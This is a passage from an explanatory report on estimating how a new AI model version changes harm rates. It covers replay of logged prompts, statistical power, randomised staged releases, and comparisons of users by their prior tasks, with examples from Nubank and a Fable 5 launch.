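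To estimate the total effect, the developer has to average each model's harm rates over its own group's mix of contexts. Averaging both models' rates over a shared mix gives τ, and the difference between the two estimates is the part of the effect that comes from changes in what users ask. A shared mix doesn't remove the effect of changes within a context, such as users trying more persistently after a refusal.

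If the developer grades 50,000 conversations from each group, the logs alone give a standard error of about 8.7 per 100,000, and a test at the 5% level would detect a reduction of 12.5 per 100,000 about 30% of the time. Adding the 5,000 prompts per model lowers the standard error to 4.6 and raises the chance of detection to about 77%, provided that covariate shift holds for both models and the mix of contexts doesn't change. Without the prompts, the developer would need to grade about 190,000 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detection. That number would rise to about 270,000 if each user contributed ten conversations with a correlation of 0.05 between them.

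A random release is less precise than replay for the same number of graded conversations, because the two models answer different requests. Unlike replay, it also exposes people to the new model's failures. It therefore makes sense to use replay first and begin a random release only if the new model looks safe enough. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar sequence at Nubank, a digital bank, which tests its customer-service agents in simulation before evaluating them with real customers. The simulation caught failed tool calls, but it used imitations of the tools that change customer records, so it could not reveal errors in the systems behind the real tools.

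The first group can be small, since 1% of users in a service with ten million conversations a week would generate about 100,000 of them. But the group has to be chosen at random, and many staged releases don't do this. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic gave customers who paid by usage full access from the first day. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for about two weeks and then require subscribers to buy credits. Comparing customers under such a plan would mix the effect of the model with differences between people who pay in different ways.

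Companies also hesitate to keep some users on an old model. Tribbia cites the engineering work, the cost of maintaining two versions and the lost benefit to users who wait. The proposed alternative is to compare users who all have the same version but used the model for different tasks before the release. A new version may improve coding more than creative writing, so people who mostly write code see a larger improvement. In simulated data, this comparison recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect of quality on engagement, and about all of it after correcting for errors in measuring what people use the model for.

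The method is less suitable for harm rates. It removes any change that affects all users of a version equally, which could be a large part of τ. It also assumes that coders and writers would have followed similar trends without the new version, and the simulation was built to satisfy that assumption.
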